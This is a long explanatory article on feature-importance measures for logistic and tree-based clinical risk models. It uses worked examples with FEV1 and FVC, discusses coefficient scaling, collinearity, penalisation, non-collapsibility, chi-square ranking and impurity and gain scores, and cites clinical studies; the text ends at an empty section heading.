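# Permutation importance and other feature-importance measures for tree-based and logistic models in clinical prediction

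## Clinical risk models and three meanings of "important"

A clinical risk model is a formula or algorithm that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease now, or will die or relapse within some period. Its inputs, such as age or a blood test, are called predictors, or features in machine-learning papers. Papers that present a risk model often include a bar chart that ranks the predictors by "importance". The bars may show the coefficients of a logistic regression, a score that a tree algorithm accumulates as it builds its trees, or the result of a method that works on any model. One such method is permutation importance, which shuffles one predictor's values among patients and records how much worse the model then performs. These measures are different quantities, and readers use the chart to answer at least three different questions.

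### From measurements to a probability

The running example uses two lung-function measurements from spirometry, a test in which the patient breathes in fully and blows out as hard as possible. Forced vital capacity (FVC) is the total volume exhaled, and forced expiratory volume in one second (FEV1) is the volume exhaled in the first second. Large, healthy lungs give high values of both.

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. *A mathematical reason for FEV1/FVC dependence on age* (Gólczewski, Lubiński and Chciałowski, 2012) reports a correlation of 0.96 between FEV1 and FVC in 2,745 healthy Polish adults who had never smoked, which leaves 7–8% of the variation in FEV1 unexplained. Disease weakens the correlation, because narrowed airways reduce the air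 exhaled in the first second more than the total. *Investigating the relationships among lung function variables in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* reports 0.77 for patients with obstructive airway disease, though it uses values expressed as a percentage of normal, which removes some of what age and height contribute to both measurements. The example here assumes a correlation of 0.9, so each measurement accounts for 81% of the variation in the other.

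Logistic regression multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds the products to a constant. The sum is the log-odds of the outcome, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the outcome's probability. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)). For example, FEV1 can be standardized so that 0 is the average patient and −1 is one standard deviation below average. With a constant of −2 and a coefficient of −0.8, the average patient has a risk of 12%. A patient at −1 has log-odds of −1.2 and a risk of 23%.

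A decision tree instead sorts patients using a series of yes-or-no questions. It might first separate patients with an FEV1 below 2 litres, then split that group at age 70. Each patient ends in a final group, or leaf, and the predicted risk is the share of training patients in that leaf who had the outcome. If 30 of 100 training patients in a leaf died, the predicted risk of death is 30%.

A single tree can change a good deal when the training patients change. A random forest therefore grows hundreds of trees, each on a random resample of patients, and averages their predictions. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the predictors. When that subset contains FVC but not FEV1, the tree can split on FVC instead, so a forest tends to spread its splits over both measurements even when one would be enough.

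Boosted-tree models add small trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the total so far, usually on the log-odds scale. If the model starts at −2 and three trees add 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 for a given patient, the total is −1.6, which corresponds to a predicted risk of 17%. Real models use many more trees. XGBoost is a widely used program of this type.

### How well a model predicts

Most importance measures depend on a performance score, and the choice of score matters. Developers should compute it on held-out data (patients not used in training), because a flexible model can memorise the patients used to train it.

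The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving all of them doesn't change it. Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly at a chosen risk cut-off, often 50%.

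The other two scores measure the accuracy of the probabilities themselves, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival. A patient with a predicted risk of 23% contributes 0.59 if they die and 0.05 if they survive. Log loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome. The same patient contributes 1.47 if they die and 0.26 if they survive.

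Accuracy can make a model look better than it is when deaths are rare. *Mortality prediction with adjuvant tamoxifen in breast cancer* (Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, 2026) tested its models on 113 held-out patients, of whom 20 died. Predicting survival for everyone would be right for 82% of them, and the most accurate model, a random forest, reached 86%. The Bayesian logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.128 and a log loss of 0.438. Giving every patient the same 17.7% risk would score 0.146 and 0.467. Lower is better on both measures, so the model does only slightly better than the constant. An importance chart can only divide what the model has learned among its predictors.

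### Three questions behind one bar chart

Calling a predictor "important" can mean that the fitted model relies heavily on it, that it adds a lot to the best possible prediction from the data, or that changing it would change the patient's outcome.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) makes these distinctions precise by defining when each kind of importance is zero. A predictor has zero functional importance if changing it while holding the others fixed never changes the model's output. It has zero risk-based importance if leaving it out does not raise the lowest achievable expected loss, which statisticians call "risk". It has zero causal importance if the distribution of outcomes is the same whatever value an intervention sets it to. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) similarly distinguishes "algorithmic" importance, which is a property of one fitted model, from "statistical"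 importance, which is a property of the relationship in the population.

The answers can differ, as an example with FEV1 and FVC shows. Suppose both measurements are standardized and the true log-odds of death are −2 − 0.8 × FEV1, whatever the patient's FVC. Three teams each fit a model. Team A uses FEV1 alone and recovers the true formula. Team B uses both measurements and ends up giving them equal weights. Team C never recorded FEV1, so it uses FVC, whose coefficient is about −0.8 × 0.9 = −0.72, where 0.9 is the correlation between the two measurements.

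| Model | Log-odds | Risk if FEV1 = −1, FVC = −1 | Risk if FEV1 = −1, FVC = −0.3 | Reliance on FVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 − 0.8 × FEV1 | 23% | 23% | none |
| B | −2 − 0.4 × FEV1 − 0.4 × FVC | 23% | 19% | half the weight |
| C | −2 − 0.72 × FVC | 22% | 14% | total |

The choice of model hardly matters for the first patient, whose FEV1 and FVC agree, but it matters a lot for the second, whose values show the pattern of narrowed airways. Such patients are a minority when the two measurements have a correlation of 0.9. All three models would look acceptable in a paper, yet their importance charts would rank FVC last for the first model, level with FEV1 for the second, and first for the third.

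How much a prediction relies on a variable depends on which model a team happened to fit. To account for this, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures one model's reliance on a variable as well as the smallest and largest reliance among all models that predict about equally well. If that range is wide, readers can learn little about the data from a single model's chart.

For all three teams, FVC adds nothing once FEV1 is available. This is a fact about the patients, and it cannot be read from Team C's chart. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a doctor may want to know which biomarkers are associated with a disease, which are needed for the best prediction, and which a given set of others could replace. In the example, FVC is associated with death but is not needed to predict it. Added value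 can also be misleading. If FEV1 and FVC were both noisy readings of the same underlying lung health, each would add little beyond the other, but dropping both from the model could make its predictions much worse.

Neither answer settles the causal question. Lung damage may cause deaths, so that a treatment that restored FEV1 would save lives. Or smoking may lower FEV1 and separately cause fatal heart disease, so that raising FEV1 would not prevent the deaths. Both explanations could produce the same records, and therefore the same models and charts. The paper on the R package *xplainfi* (2026) warns that feature importance does not imply a causal effect.

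Raskutti and colleagues prove several conditions under which the three kinds of zero importance coincide. Zero added value means that the outcome is independent of the predictor given all the others, provided that the class of models contains the true probabilities and the expected loss is lowest only at those probabilities, as with log loss. For zero functional importance to coincide as well, their result requires the outcome to be an exact function of the predictors and no predictor to be determined by the rest. Causal importance matches unadjusted association if the predictor's value was assigned at random, as in a randomised trial. Clinical records rarely come close to meeting these conditions, because death is not an exact function of blood test results, many tests nearly duplicate one another, and lung function is not randomly assigned.

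Published mortality studies differ on whether FEV1 or FVC is more strongly associated with death. *FEV1 Is a Better Predictor of Mortality than FVC* (Menezes, Pérez-Padilla and colleagues, 2014) found that, in three Latin American cities, each extra litre of FEV1 was associated with a 38% lower death rate after adjustment (95% confidence interval 17% to 54%). For FVC the reduction was 19%, with an interval that included no reduction. The AUC for death from any cause was also higher for FEV1, in both men and women. *Association of lung function with the risk of cardiovascular diseases* found a stronger association for FVC among American patients with diabetes. The quarter with the lowest FVC died at 4.15 times the rate of the highest quarter, compared with 2.96 times for FEV1, although the confidence intervals overlap widely. *Association between triglyceride-glucose index and all-cause mortality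 in non-diabetic patients* followed people with fibrotic lung disease and kept only FVC because the lung measures correlated above 0.7 and deaths were few, which was sensible with so little data. As with Team C, FEV1 gets no importance in this study because it was never in the model.

### One patient or all patients, one model or any model

The scores so far are global, giving one number per predictor for the whole model. A local explanation concerns a single patient's prediction. The best-known method, SHAP, takes the difference between that patient's predicted risk and the average prediction and divides it among the predictors. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the average risk is 10% and the patient's is 15%. SHAP might attribute +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications.

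Global and local importance can differ greatly. In the same primer's random forest for coronary artery disease, the type of chest pain and the slope of one segment of the exercise electrocardiogram both rank high overall. For a randomly chosen patient (number 22), chest pain type lowered the predicted risk by 15 percentage points and the slope raised it by 14, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The patient's predicted risk was still 19 points below average, mostly because of smaller contributions from other features. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over many patients gives a global ranking, which is how most clinical papers use SHAP.

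Importance measures are also either model-specific or model-agnostic. Model-specific measures use the internals of one type of model, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression or the splits of a tree. Model-agnostic measures, including permutation importance, use only inputs and outputs, so the same procedure works on a regression, a forest or a neural network. Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against model-specific measures when explanations have to be compared across models.

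### What clinical papers do

Current papers often do what that advice rules out. Muşat, Bunea and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Sepsis Outcome Prediction*, drew on 12,286 hospitalisations at a large emergency hospital in Bucharest and trained five types of model, holding out 20% of the data for testing. To separate patients who died from those who left alive, the best model, a form of boosted trees, reached an AUC of 0.920 and an accuracy of 84%. On the same predictors logistic regression reached 0.898 and the random forest 0.889. The supplement then assigns a measure to each type of model:

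- the random forest and the standard boosted trees get impurity importance, the total reduction in outcome mixing that a predictor's splits achieve;
- logistic regression gets the absolute size of its standardised coefficients;
- the support vector classifier, which draws a boundary between the two outcome groups and supplies no score of its own, gets permutation importance.

The main text shows only SHAP values for the best model. If two of the feature rankings disagree, a reader cannot tell whether the difference comes from the models or from the importance measures.

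The sepsis data also contain closely related measurements, similar to FEV1 and FVC. The 40 laboratory tests in the best model include eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, as both a percentage and a count, and clotting time in three different units. The paper's main finding is the importance of the eosinophil percentage, but its rank must depend partly on how the model divided credit between the percentage and the count. The timing of the tests is another reason for caution, because each laboratory value is the patient's mean over the entire stay and, for those who died, can include results from the last days. A high rank on such data is weak support for the paper's suggestion that low eosinophils could serve as an early warning.

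A working group convened by the UK medicines regulator saw the same mixture of measures. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) presents odds ratios for logistic regression, impurity importance for a random forest and permutation importance for a neural network, all for one heart-attack task on 10,000 synthetic patients. Age ranked first in the forest and second in the network, but was not among the top ten entries for the logistic regression. The regulators concluded that developers should assess several models before choosing one. That is reasonable, but the measure changed along with the model, so some of the disagreement may come from the measures alone.

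The tamoxifen study took the same approach with 568 women and men with breast cancer, 110 of whom died. It chose impurity importance for the forest, a related score called gain for XGBoost, absolute coefficients for logistic regression and permutation importance for the support vector machine. It also used SHAP for XGBoost. The study gave no ranking for the support vector machine because the researchers could not extract importance from it. White race and age were the top two features in the other three rankings.

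The table of patients makes that agreement less reassuring. The database has separate labels for "White" and "Caucasian", which ordinarily mean the same thing. Of the 244 patients labelled "White", 97 died; of the 183 labelled "Caucasian", 7 died. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan mention biological or socioeconomic differences and biased recruitment as possible reasons. Since the records come from 12 international sites, a more likely explanation is that the label partly indicates which site contributed the patient, along with that site's case mix and length of follow-up. The models rely on the label, and it may well improve prediction within this database. At a hospital that uses only one of the two words, it would be useless or misleading, and replacing one word with the other would not change any patient's chance of survival.

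## Logistic-regression coefficients as importance scores

The Bucharest sepsis study and the tamoxifen study ranked the predictors in their logistic regressions by absolute coefficient size. Reviews of machine learning in medicine endorse this practice. Manduchi, Romano and Moore (2021), in *The promise of automated machine learning*, say that coefficients reflect importance when the features share a scale, and Padmanabhan and colleagues call standardised coefficients a "straightforward" measure. This is roughly right when the predictors are uncorrelated and each enters the model as a single linear term, but few clinical models meet these conditions.

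### Coefficients and odds ratios

With k predictors, logistic regression fits the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

The coefficient b₁ is the change in the log-odds when x₁ rises by one unit and the other predictors stay fixed. The same rise multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by exp(b₁), the odds ratio.

In the FEV1 example, the coefficient of −0.8 means that a drop of one standard deviation in FEV1 multiplies the odds of death by e^0.8, or 2.2. For an average patient, this raises the risk from 12% to 23%. For a patient whose other illnesses already put the risk at 50%, the same drop raises it to 69%. The odds ratio is the same for both patients, but the risk rises by 11 percentage points for the first and 19 for the second.

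### Units and standardisation

The size of a coefficient depends on the predictor's unit of measurement. Gelman (2007), in *Scaling regression inputs by dividing by two standard deviations*, gives the example of a regression of log earnings on height, where the coefficient is 0.024 with height in inches and 1,549 with height in miles. A clinical model has to combine variables measured in years or millimoles per litre with yes-or-no diagnoses, and no natural unit makes them comparable.

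Suppose that in a mortality model, age has a coefficient of 0.05 per year and a diagnosis present in 1% of patients has a coefficient of 1.5, an odds ratio of 4.5. Judged by the raw coefficients, the diagnosis looks 30 times as important as age. Standardising multiplies each coefficient by the standard deviation of its predictor. If age has a standard deviation of 15 years, its standardised coefficient is 0.75. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no predictor with prevalence q is √(q(1 − q)), which is about 0.1 for the diagnosis, so its standardised coefficient is only 0.15.

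Gelman proposes a different scale, which produces a tie in this example. He divides numeric predictors by two standard deviations and leaves yes-or-no predictors alone, because a common yes-or-no predictor has a standard deviation near 0.5, so going from "no" to "yes" is a step of about two standard deviations.

| Scale | Age | Diagnosis | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit (a year; yes against no) | 0.05 | 1.5 | diagnosis |
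| One standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.15 | age |
| Gelman's rule | 1.5 | 1.5 | neither |

All three rows describe the same model and give every patient the same predicted risk. For a patient of average age, the diagnosis coefficient of 1.5 raises that risk from 12% to 38%, but it matters little across the whole population because only 1 patient in 100 has the diagnosis. Gelman acknowledges that his rule may overstate the importance of rare yes-or-no predictors because it uses a full step from "no" to "yes".

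People read coefficient tables quickly and compare the numbers whether or not they should, so standardising by default helps by making that comparison less misleading. One of Gelman's examples is a logistic model of rodents in New York apartments. On the raw scale, one extra physical defect in the apartment (0.49) seems to matter about as much as having a Hispanic resident (0.51). After rescaling, the coefficient for defects is 1.47, while the coefficient for having a Hispanic resident is still 0.51.

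Epidemiologists have objected strongly to standardised coefficients. Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui (1986), in *The fallacy of employing standardized regression coefficients and correlations*, reject them as measures of effect because a standard deviation depends on which patients a study enrols. If a trial admits only people between 65 and 80, the standard deviation of age might be 4 years, and the standardised coefficient for age drops from 0.75 to 0.20 although the effect of each year is unchanged. In a specialist clinic where half the patients have the diagnosis, the standardised coefficient for the diagnosis rises from 0.15 to 0.75. Gelman, crediting the point to King, acknowledges this problem for comparisons between datasets and recommends his scale only as an aid to interpreting a single model.

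He also reports an objection from Bring about correlated predictors. The standard deviation describes how much a predictor varies overall, while the coefficient describes a change with the other predictors held fixed. In the running example, FEV1 has a standard deviation of 1 overall but only √(1 − 0.81), or 0.44, among patients with the same FVC. Its standardised coefficient therefore describes a change more than twice the standard deviation among such patients.

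*Describing, Resampling, Validating, and Simplifying the Model*, a set of course notes on regression, advises against standardised coefficients and instead compares predictions at the lower and upper quartiles of each continuous predictor. If age is roughly normally distributed, its quartiles lie about 20 years apart, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7. A quartile comparison is easier to explain to a clinician than a standard deviation, but it doesn't help with the rare diagnosis, because both quartiles are "no".

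### Categories and curves

Some predictors need more than one coefficient. A model usually represents smoking status (never, former, current) with two yes-or-no variables, each comparing one category with a reference category. Suppose never-smokers are the reference, and the coefficients are 0.4 for former smokers and 1.0 for current smokers. If the analyst makes current smokers the reference instead, the coefficients become −0.6 for former smokers and −1.0 for never-smokers. The model's predictions stay the same, but the coefficient for former smokers changes sign and its absolute value grows by half.

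Padmanabhan and colleagues combine a categorical predictor's coefficients into one score, the square root of the sum of their squares. The score depends on the reference category. For smoking, it is 1.08 with never-smokers as the reference, 1.17 with current smokers and 0.72 with former smokers. Standardising the yes-or-no variables beforehand does not generally remove this dependence. The combined score also no longer corresponds to any odds ratio.

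Curved relationships cause a similar problem. Suppose a model contains −0.10 × age + 0.0015 × age². Going from 40 to 50 adds 0.35 to the log-odds (an odds ratio of 1.4), and going from 70 to 80 adds 1.25 (an odds ratio of 3.5). Risk rises with age throughout this range even though the coefficient of age is negative, because that coefficient is the slope at age zero. If the analyst measures age from 60 instead, the coefficient becomes +0.08, again with no change in any prediction. The course notes call the effect of raising age² by one unit at constant age "meaningless", since a patient's age² cannot change while their age stays the same. Comparing predictions at two stated ages avoids the problem because it takes both terms into account.

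### Collinearity

Predictors are collinear when some can be closely predicted from the others. The data then contain little information about how the outcome changes with one predictor while the rest stay fixed. In linear regression, correlation multiplies the variance of a predictor's estimated coefficient by the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that predictor's variation that the other predictors explain. The same factor applies approximately to logistic regression.

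At a correlation of 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − 0.81), or 5.3, so standard errors are 2.3 times as large. Suppose lower FEV1 and lower FVC each raise the risk of death, with true coefficients of −0.4 per standard deviation, and each coefficient would have a standard error of 0.20 if the two measures were uncorrelated. The FVC estimate would then have the wrong sign in about 2% of studies. With the correlation of 0.9, its standard error is 0.46, and about 19% of studies would report that a larger FVC goes with a higher risk of death.

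When chance makes the FVC coefficient too high, it tends to make the FEV1 coefficient too low. The errors largely cancel when the two are added, so the sum stays near −0.8 with a standard error of only 0.21. The model can therefore predict well for patients whose two measurements agree, even though the individual bars in its importance chart are close to arbitrary. Any ranking of the sepsis study's logistic coefficients would be vulnerable to the same problem, because the study has three versions of clotting time.

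A coefficient with an unexpected sign can be correct. FVC can have a positive coefficient in a model that includes FEV1, because for a given FEV1 a higher FVC means more severely narrowed airways. The negative unadjusted association and the positive adjusted one are then both correct, and neither is necessarily the causal effect.

### Lasso and ridge

Many prediction models use a penalty that keeps coefficients small. The lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, and ridge regression penalises the sum of their squares. The two treat near-duplicate predictors differently.

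If FEV1 and FVC were exact copies, the model's predictions would depend only on the sum of their weights. If that sum were 0.8, the lasso penalty would be proportional to 0.8 for every split with both weights positive, so lasso would not favor any of these splits. The ridge penalty would be proportional to 0.8² = 0.64 if one copy had all the weight and to 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 if each had half, so ridge would split the weight equally.

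With linear regression, we can work through the arithmetic for predictors that are nearly the same, and logistic regression behaves similarly. Suppose the outcome is walking distance, the predictors are FEV1 and FVC, and all three are standardised. Walking distance has a correlation of 0.50 with FEV1 and 0.45 with FVC, and the two lung measurements have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Without a penalty, FEV1 gets a coefficient of 0.50 and FVC gets zero, because FVC adds nothing to the prediction once FEV1 is known.

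Suppose the lasso adds a penalty of 0.1 per unit of weight to half the mean squared error. Adding weight to FEV1 at first reduces half the mean squared error by 0.50 per unit. This rate falls as the weight grows, until it equals the penalty at a weight of 0.40. By then, the rate for adding FVC has fallen from 0.45 to 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.09, which is less than 0.1, so FVC stays out of the model.

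Under ridge, the added penalty for increasing a predictor's weight is proportional to the weight it already has, so giving FVC a small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. With a penalty of 0.25 times the sum of squared weights, FEV1 gets 0.24 and FVC gets 0.16. FVC's bar is now two-thirds as long as FEV1's, although FVC contributes nothing to the best prediction.

The lasso gives the more accurate picture here, but in another small sample FVC could have the higher correlation with walking distance, and the lasso would then favour it over FEV1. A predictor's absence from a lasso model is therefore weak evidence that it is unrelated to the outcome. Ridge is more stable but assigns importance to redundant predictors. Readers may not know which kind of model they are looking at, because scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies a ridge penalty to logistic regression by default.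 Both penalties also depend on the units of the predictors, so the choice of scale affects a penalised model's predictions as well as the chart.

### Why coefficients change when an unrelated predictor is added

In logistic regression, unlike linear regression, adding a predictor can change the true coefficients of the predictors already in the model, even when it is uncorrelated with them. This happens because the odds ratio is non-collapsible, meaning that the odds ratio for a whole population can differ from the odds ratio in every group within it, even without confounding.

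In a hypothetical example, two groups of patients are the same size, and an exposure that is equally common in both multiplies the odds of the outcome by 4.

| Patients | Risk without exposure | Risk with exposure | Risk difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 20% | 50% | 30 points | 4 |
| High-risk group | 80% | 94% | 14 points | 4 |
| Both together | 50% | 72% | 22 points | 2.58 |

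With exposure, the odds go from 0.25 to 1 in the low-risk group and from 4 to 16 in the high-risk group. Pooling the groups gives average risks of 50% without exposure and 72% with it, or odds of 1 and 2.58. A logistic regression on exposure alone would give a coefficient of 0.95. Adding group to the model raises that coefficient to 1.39, even though group and exposure are unrelated. The pooled risk difference, however, equals the average of the two groups' risk differences.

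Randomisation does not prevent this. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) describes a trial in which the treatment's odds ratio is 5 in each of two groups but 4.1 overall. The gap grows with the difference in baseline risk between the groups, as *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) explains. With the odds ratio of 4 from the table, baseline risks of 40% and 60% give a pooled odds ratio of 3.8, and risks of 5% and 95% give 1.4.

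Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, brought the problem to the attention of sociologists. In her artificial data, intelligence and sex both predict going to university but are unrelated to each other. The coefficient for intelligence is 0.80 on its own and 0.99 once sex is in the model. She explains this by picturing an unobserved tendency towards the outcome, made up of the predictors' contributions and a random remainder. Logistic regression fixes the variance of the remainder at 3.29. Leaving out a predictor makes the true remainder larger, so the model has to shrink its whole scale to fit, and the remaining coefficients shrink with it. If the omitted predictor has coefficient b₂ and is unrelated to the others, they shrink by a factor of about

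√(3.29 / (3.29 + b₂² × variance of the omitted predictor))

If a logistic model omits a predictor with a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 2, the estimate of another coefficient whose true value is 1 should fall to 0.67. In Mood's 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimate fell further, to 0.61 on average. When the omitted predictor's coefficient was 0.5, the estimate fell only to 0.95.

When the omitted predictor is correlated with one in the model, the included predictor also picks up part of its effect. In the earlier example, Team C had FVC but not FEV1. The correlation alone gives FVC a coefficient of −0.72, and the 19% of FEV1's variation that FVC does not account for shrinks this slightly, to −0.71. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) makes the more general point that non-collapsibility can move an odds ratio towards 1 but never past it, whereas confounding can easily reverse its direction.

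Mood notes that omitted predictors unrelated to those in the model do not affect which included predictor has the largest effect, so non-collapsibility is no reason to distrust an importance chart that ranks predictors within one model. Comparing coefficients between models is riskier. If age has a coefficient of 0.05 in one hospital's model and 0.06 in another's, the difference may arise only because the second model's other predictors explain more of the outcome. Similarly, a coefficient that grows after adjustment does not prove that the adjustment removed confounding.

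A coefficient's precision can also mislead. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) describes how adjusting for a strong predictor makes the treatment coefficient less precise but also larger, which can make the test of treatment more powerful. This apparent paradox put researchers off adjusting for years.

Researchers disagree about how far the warning should go. Mood (2017), in *Logistic regression*, reports a widespread change in how researchers present odds ratios since her original paper, while Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, defends many of the usual comparisons. Both odds ratios in the table above are correct. The 2.58 compares exposed and unexposed people across the whole population, and the 4 compares them within the same risk group. It is a mistake to treat them as two estimates of the same quantity. Models built on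 risk ratios avoid this problem because the log relative risk is collapsible and the log odds ratio is not (*Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?*, 2026).

### Ranking by likelihood-ratio chi-square

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, recommends ranking predictors by how much worse the model fits without each one. The analyst fits the full model, removes one predictor with all its terms, and refits it. The likelihood-ratio chi-square is twice the drop in the log-likelihood. Since the log-likelihood is minus the log loss times the number of patients, a rise in log loss from 0.420 to 0.435 among 1,000 training patients gives a chi-square of 2 × 1,000 × 0.015 = 30.

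A useless predictor has an expected chi-square of about 1 if it has one coefficient and about 3 if it has three, because extra terms always fit some noise. The default importance plot in Harrell's software therefore subtracts each predictor's degrees of freedom (its number of coefficients) from its chi-square (*Package 'rms'*).

This solves the coding problems. Changing years to months, choosing another reference category or measuring age from 60 does not alter the fit of an unpenalised model, so it does not alter the chi-square. Smoking gets one score for both its coefficients, and age gets one for its straight and squared terms together. For a predictor with a single modest coefficient b and standard deviation s, the chi-square is roughly

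n × p(1 − p) × (b × s)² × (1 − R²)

where n is the number of patients, p is the average risk and R² is again the share of the predictor's variation that the others account for. The formula contains the squared standardised coefficient, together with a discount for redundancy. With 1,000 patients, a 12% risk and uncorrelated predictors, age scores about 60. The diagnosis scores about 2 by the formula and about 4 by a direct calculation, which is more accurate for so large a coefficient. Only ten of the patients have it.

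The discount lowers the scores of near-duplicate predictors. At a correlation of 0.9, FEV1 and FVC each keep only 19% of the chi-square they would have had if uncorrelated, and both may rank low in a model that depends heavily on lung function. Harrell's software can test a group of predictors together, which would show their joint contribution. The chi-square also grows with the number of patients, so its absolute size cannot be compared between studies.

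A ranking by chi-square is still an estimate from one sample. Harrell uses the bootstrap to show its uncertainty. He draws patients at random with replacement until the new sample is as large as the original, refits the model, ranks the predictors again, and repeats this about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a predictor's ranks gives a 95% interval for its rank. He gave this advice in *Problem comparing hazard ratios* (Harrell, 2010) to a researcher who had tried to make markers ranging from 0.1 to 1.6 comparable with others ranging from 5,000 to 9,000 by rescaling each to run from 0 to 1.

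Confidence intervals for importance ranks can be very wide. *How to Do Bad Biomarker Research* (2022) ranks 213 candidate proteins by how well they predict survival in 54 patients with malignant glioma, a brain cancer, after adjusting for age, tumour grade and radiation. The apparently best protein has rank 213, with a 95% interval from 30 to 213, so the data can rule out little more than that it is among the 29 worst. The apparently worst protein, at rank 1, has an interval from 4 to 198. This is an extreme case, with about 34 deaths for 213 candidates, and a model with ten predictors and thousands of deaths should give much narrower intervals.

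Even with few predictors, the ranking can be unreliable. In a simulation from the course notes, 60 patients have two predictors with exactly equal effects and three with none. One of the real predictors accounts for 77% of the explained variation and the other for 51% (the shares overlap, so they need not add up to 100%). A bar chart would make the first look clearly more important, but the bootstrap intervals are nearly identical, at 31% to 90% and 32% to 90%.

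Even these intervals may be too narrow for ranks. In his 2010 message, Harrell cites work by Hall and Miller showing that the ordinary bootstrap can give inaccurate intervals for ranks, particularly with many predictors. In one of their examples, the more accurate intervals were at least as long as the ordinary ones.

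## Importance scores built into decision trees, forests and boosted trees

Training a random forest can provide a measure of each predictor's importance, even though the model has no coefficients to rank. At every split, the algorithm picks the predictor and cut-off that best separate patients with the outcome from patients without it. Impurity importance, also known as Gini importance or mean decrease in impurity, adds up the improvement in separation from each predictor's splits. According to Padmanabhan and colleagues, it is more common than permutation importance for tree models because it comes directly from building the model.

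### Gini impurity

If a share p of a group of patients had the outcome, the group's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p), the probability that two random draws from the group give patients with different outcomes. It is 0 when all or none of the patients had the outcome and peaks at 0.5 when half did.

Suppose 20 of 100 patients die. The impurity is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. A threshold for lactate, a blood marker that rises when tissues lack oxygen, separates 30 patients with 15 deaths from 70 patients with 5 deaths. The two groups have impurities of 0.5 and 0.133, and their average, weighted by size, is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.133 = 0.243. Lactate's credit for this split is 0.32 − 0.243 = 0.077.

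The tree then splits each group again. A split further down affects fewer patients, so the algorithm multiplies the split's drop in impurity by the share of patients who reach it.

| Split | Deaths/patients in the two new groups | Drop in impurity | Share of patients | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate, all patients | 15/30 and 5/70 | 0.077 | 100% | 0.077 |
| Age, high-lactate group | 10/12 and 5/18 | 0.148 | 30% | 0.044 |
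| Lactate at a lower threshold, remaining group | 4/20 and 1/50 | 0.013 | 70% | 0.009 |

Lactate's total is 0.086 and age's is 0.044. Without the weighting, age would rank first. *A Random Forest Guided Tour* (2015) gives the standard definition for a forest, which averages these totals over all trees. If lactate scores 0.086 in one tree, 0.050 in another and 0 in a third that never uses it, its average is 0.045.

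Software often rescales the scores to add up to 1, which would give lactate 66% and age 34% in the single tree. The rescaled scores don't show how well the model predicts, because they add up to 1 even for a forest that predicts poorly.

### Gain, cover and split count

Boosted trees have a similar score called gain, the total reduction in training loss from a predictor's splits. XGBoost also reports the split count, the number of times the trees split on the predictor, and cover, which roughly measures how many patients pass through those splits. For a yes-or-no outcome, cover counts each patient as p(1 − p), where p is the risk predicted by the earlier trees, so a patient at 50% risk counts as 0.25 and a patient at 2% risk counts as about 0.02.

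The XGBoost documentation includes an example with 84 arthritis patients who received a treatment or a placebo. The model predicts marked improvement from variables that include age in years and several yes-or-no indicators for age groups.

| Predictor | Gain | Cover | Splits (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in years | 62% | 67% | 39 |
| Treatment | 29% | 12% | 6 |
| Sex | 5% | 5% | 5 |
| Age group around 60 | 2% | 5% | 3 |
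| Age group around 30 | 2% | 8% | 3 |

Treatment and sex have almost the same split count, but treatment has six times the gain. Sex ranks third by gain and fifth by cover. A branch can split only once on a yes-or-no predictor but repeatedly on age, which raises age's split count even when the later splits achieve little. The documentation advises against using the split count without a specific reason, yet XGBoost's *Python API Reference* for an older release lists it as the default, under the name "weight". Two analysts with the same model could therefore publish different charts without meaning to.

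Gain can also fall when a feature becomes more important to the model. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares two small trees that compute a risk score from fever and cough. In model A, the score is 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Model B adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, so cough matters more than it did in A, and more than fever does, but its gain is lower than in A.

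Suppose the four combinations of symptoms are equally common and the outcomes match the scores exactly. Model A splits on fever first, which removes 400 of the 1,200 units of variance, and the cough splits below remove the other 800. Model B splits on cough first, which removes 625 of the 1,425 units, and the fever splits below remove the other 800. Cough's gain therefore falls from 800 in model A to 625 in model B, where it ranks below fever. The order of the splits affects the ranking because most of the credit for the combination of symptoms goes to the lower splits. Permutation importance and average absolute SHAP values both rank cough first in model B.

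### Predictors with many cut points

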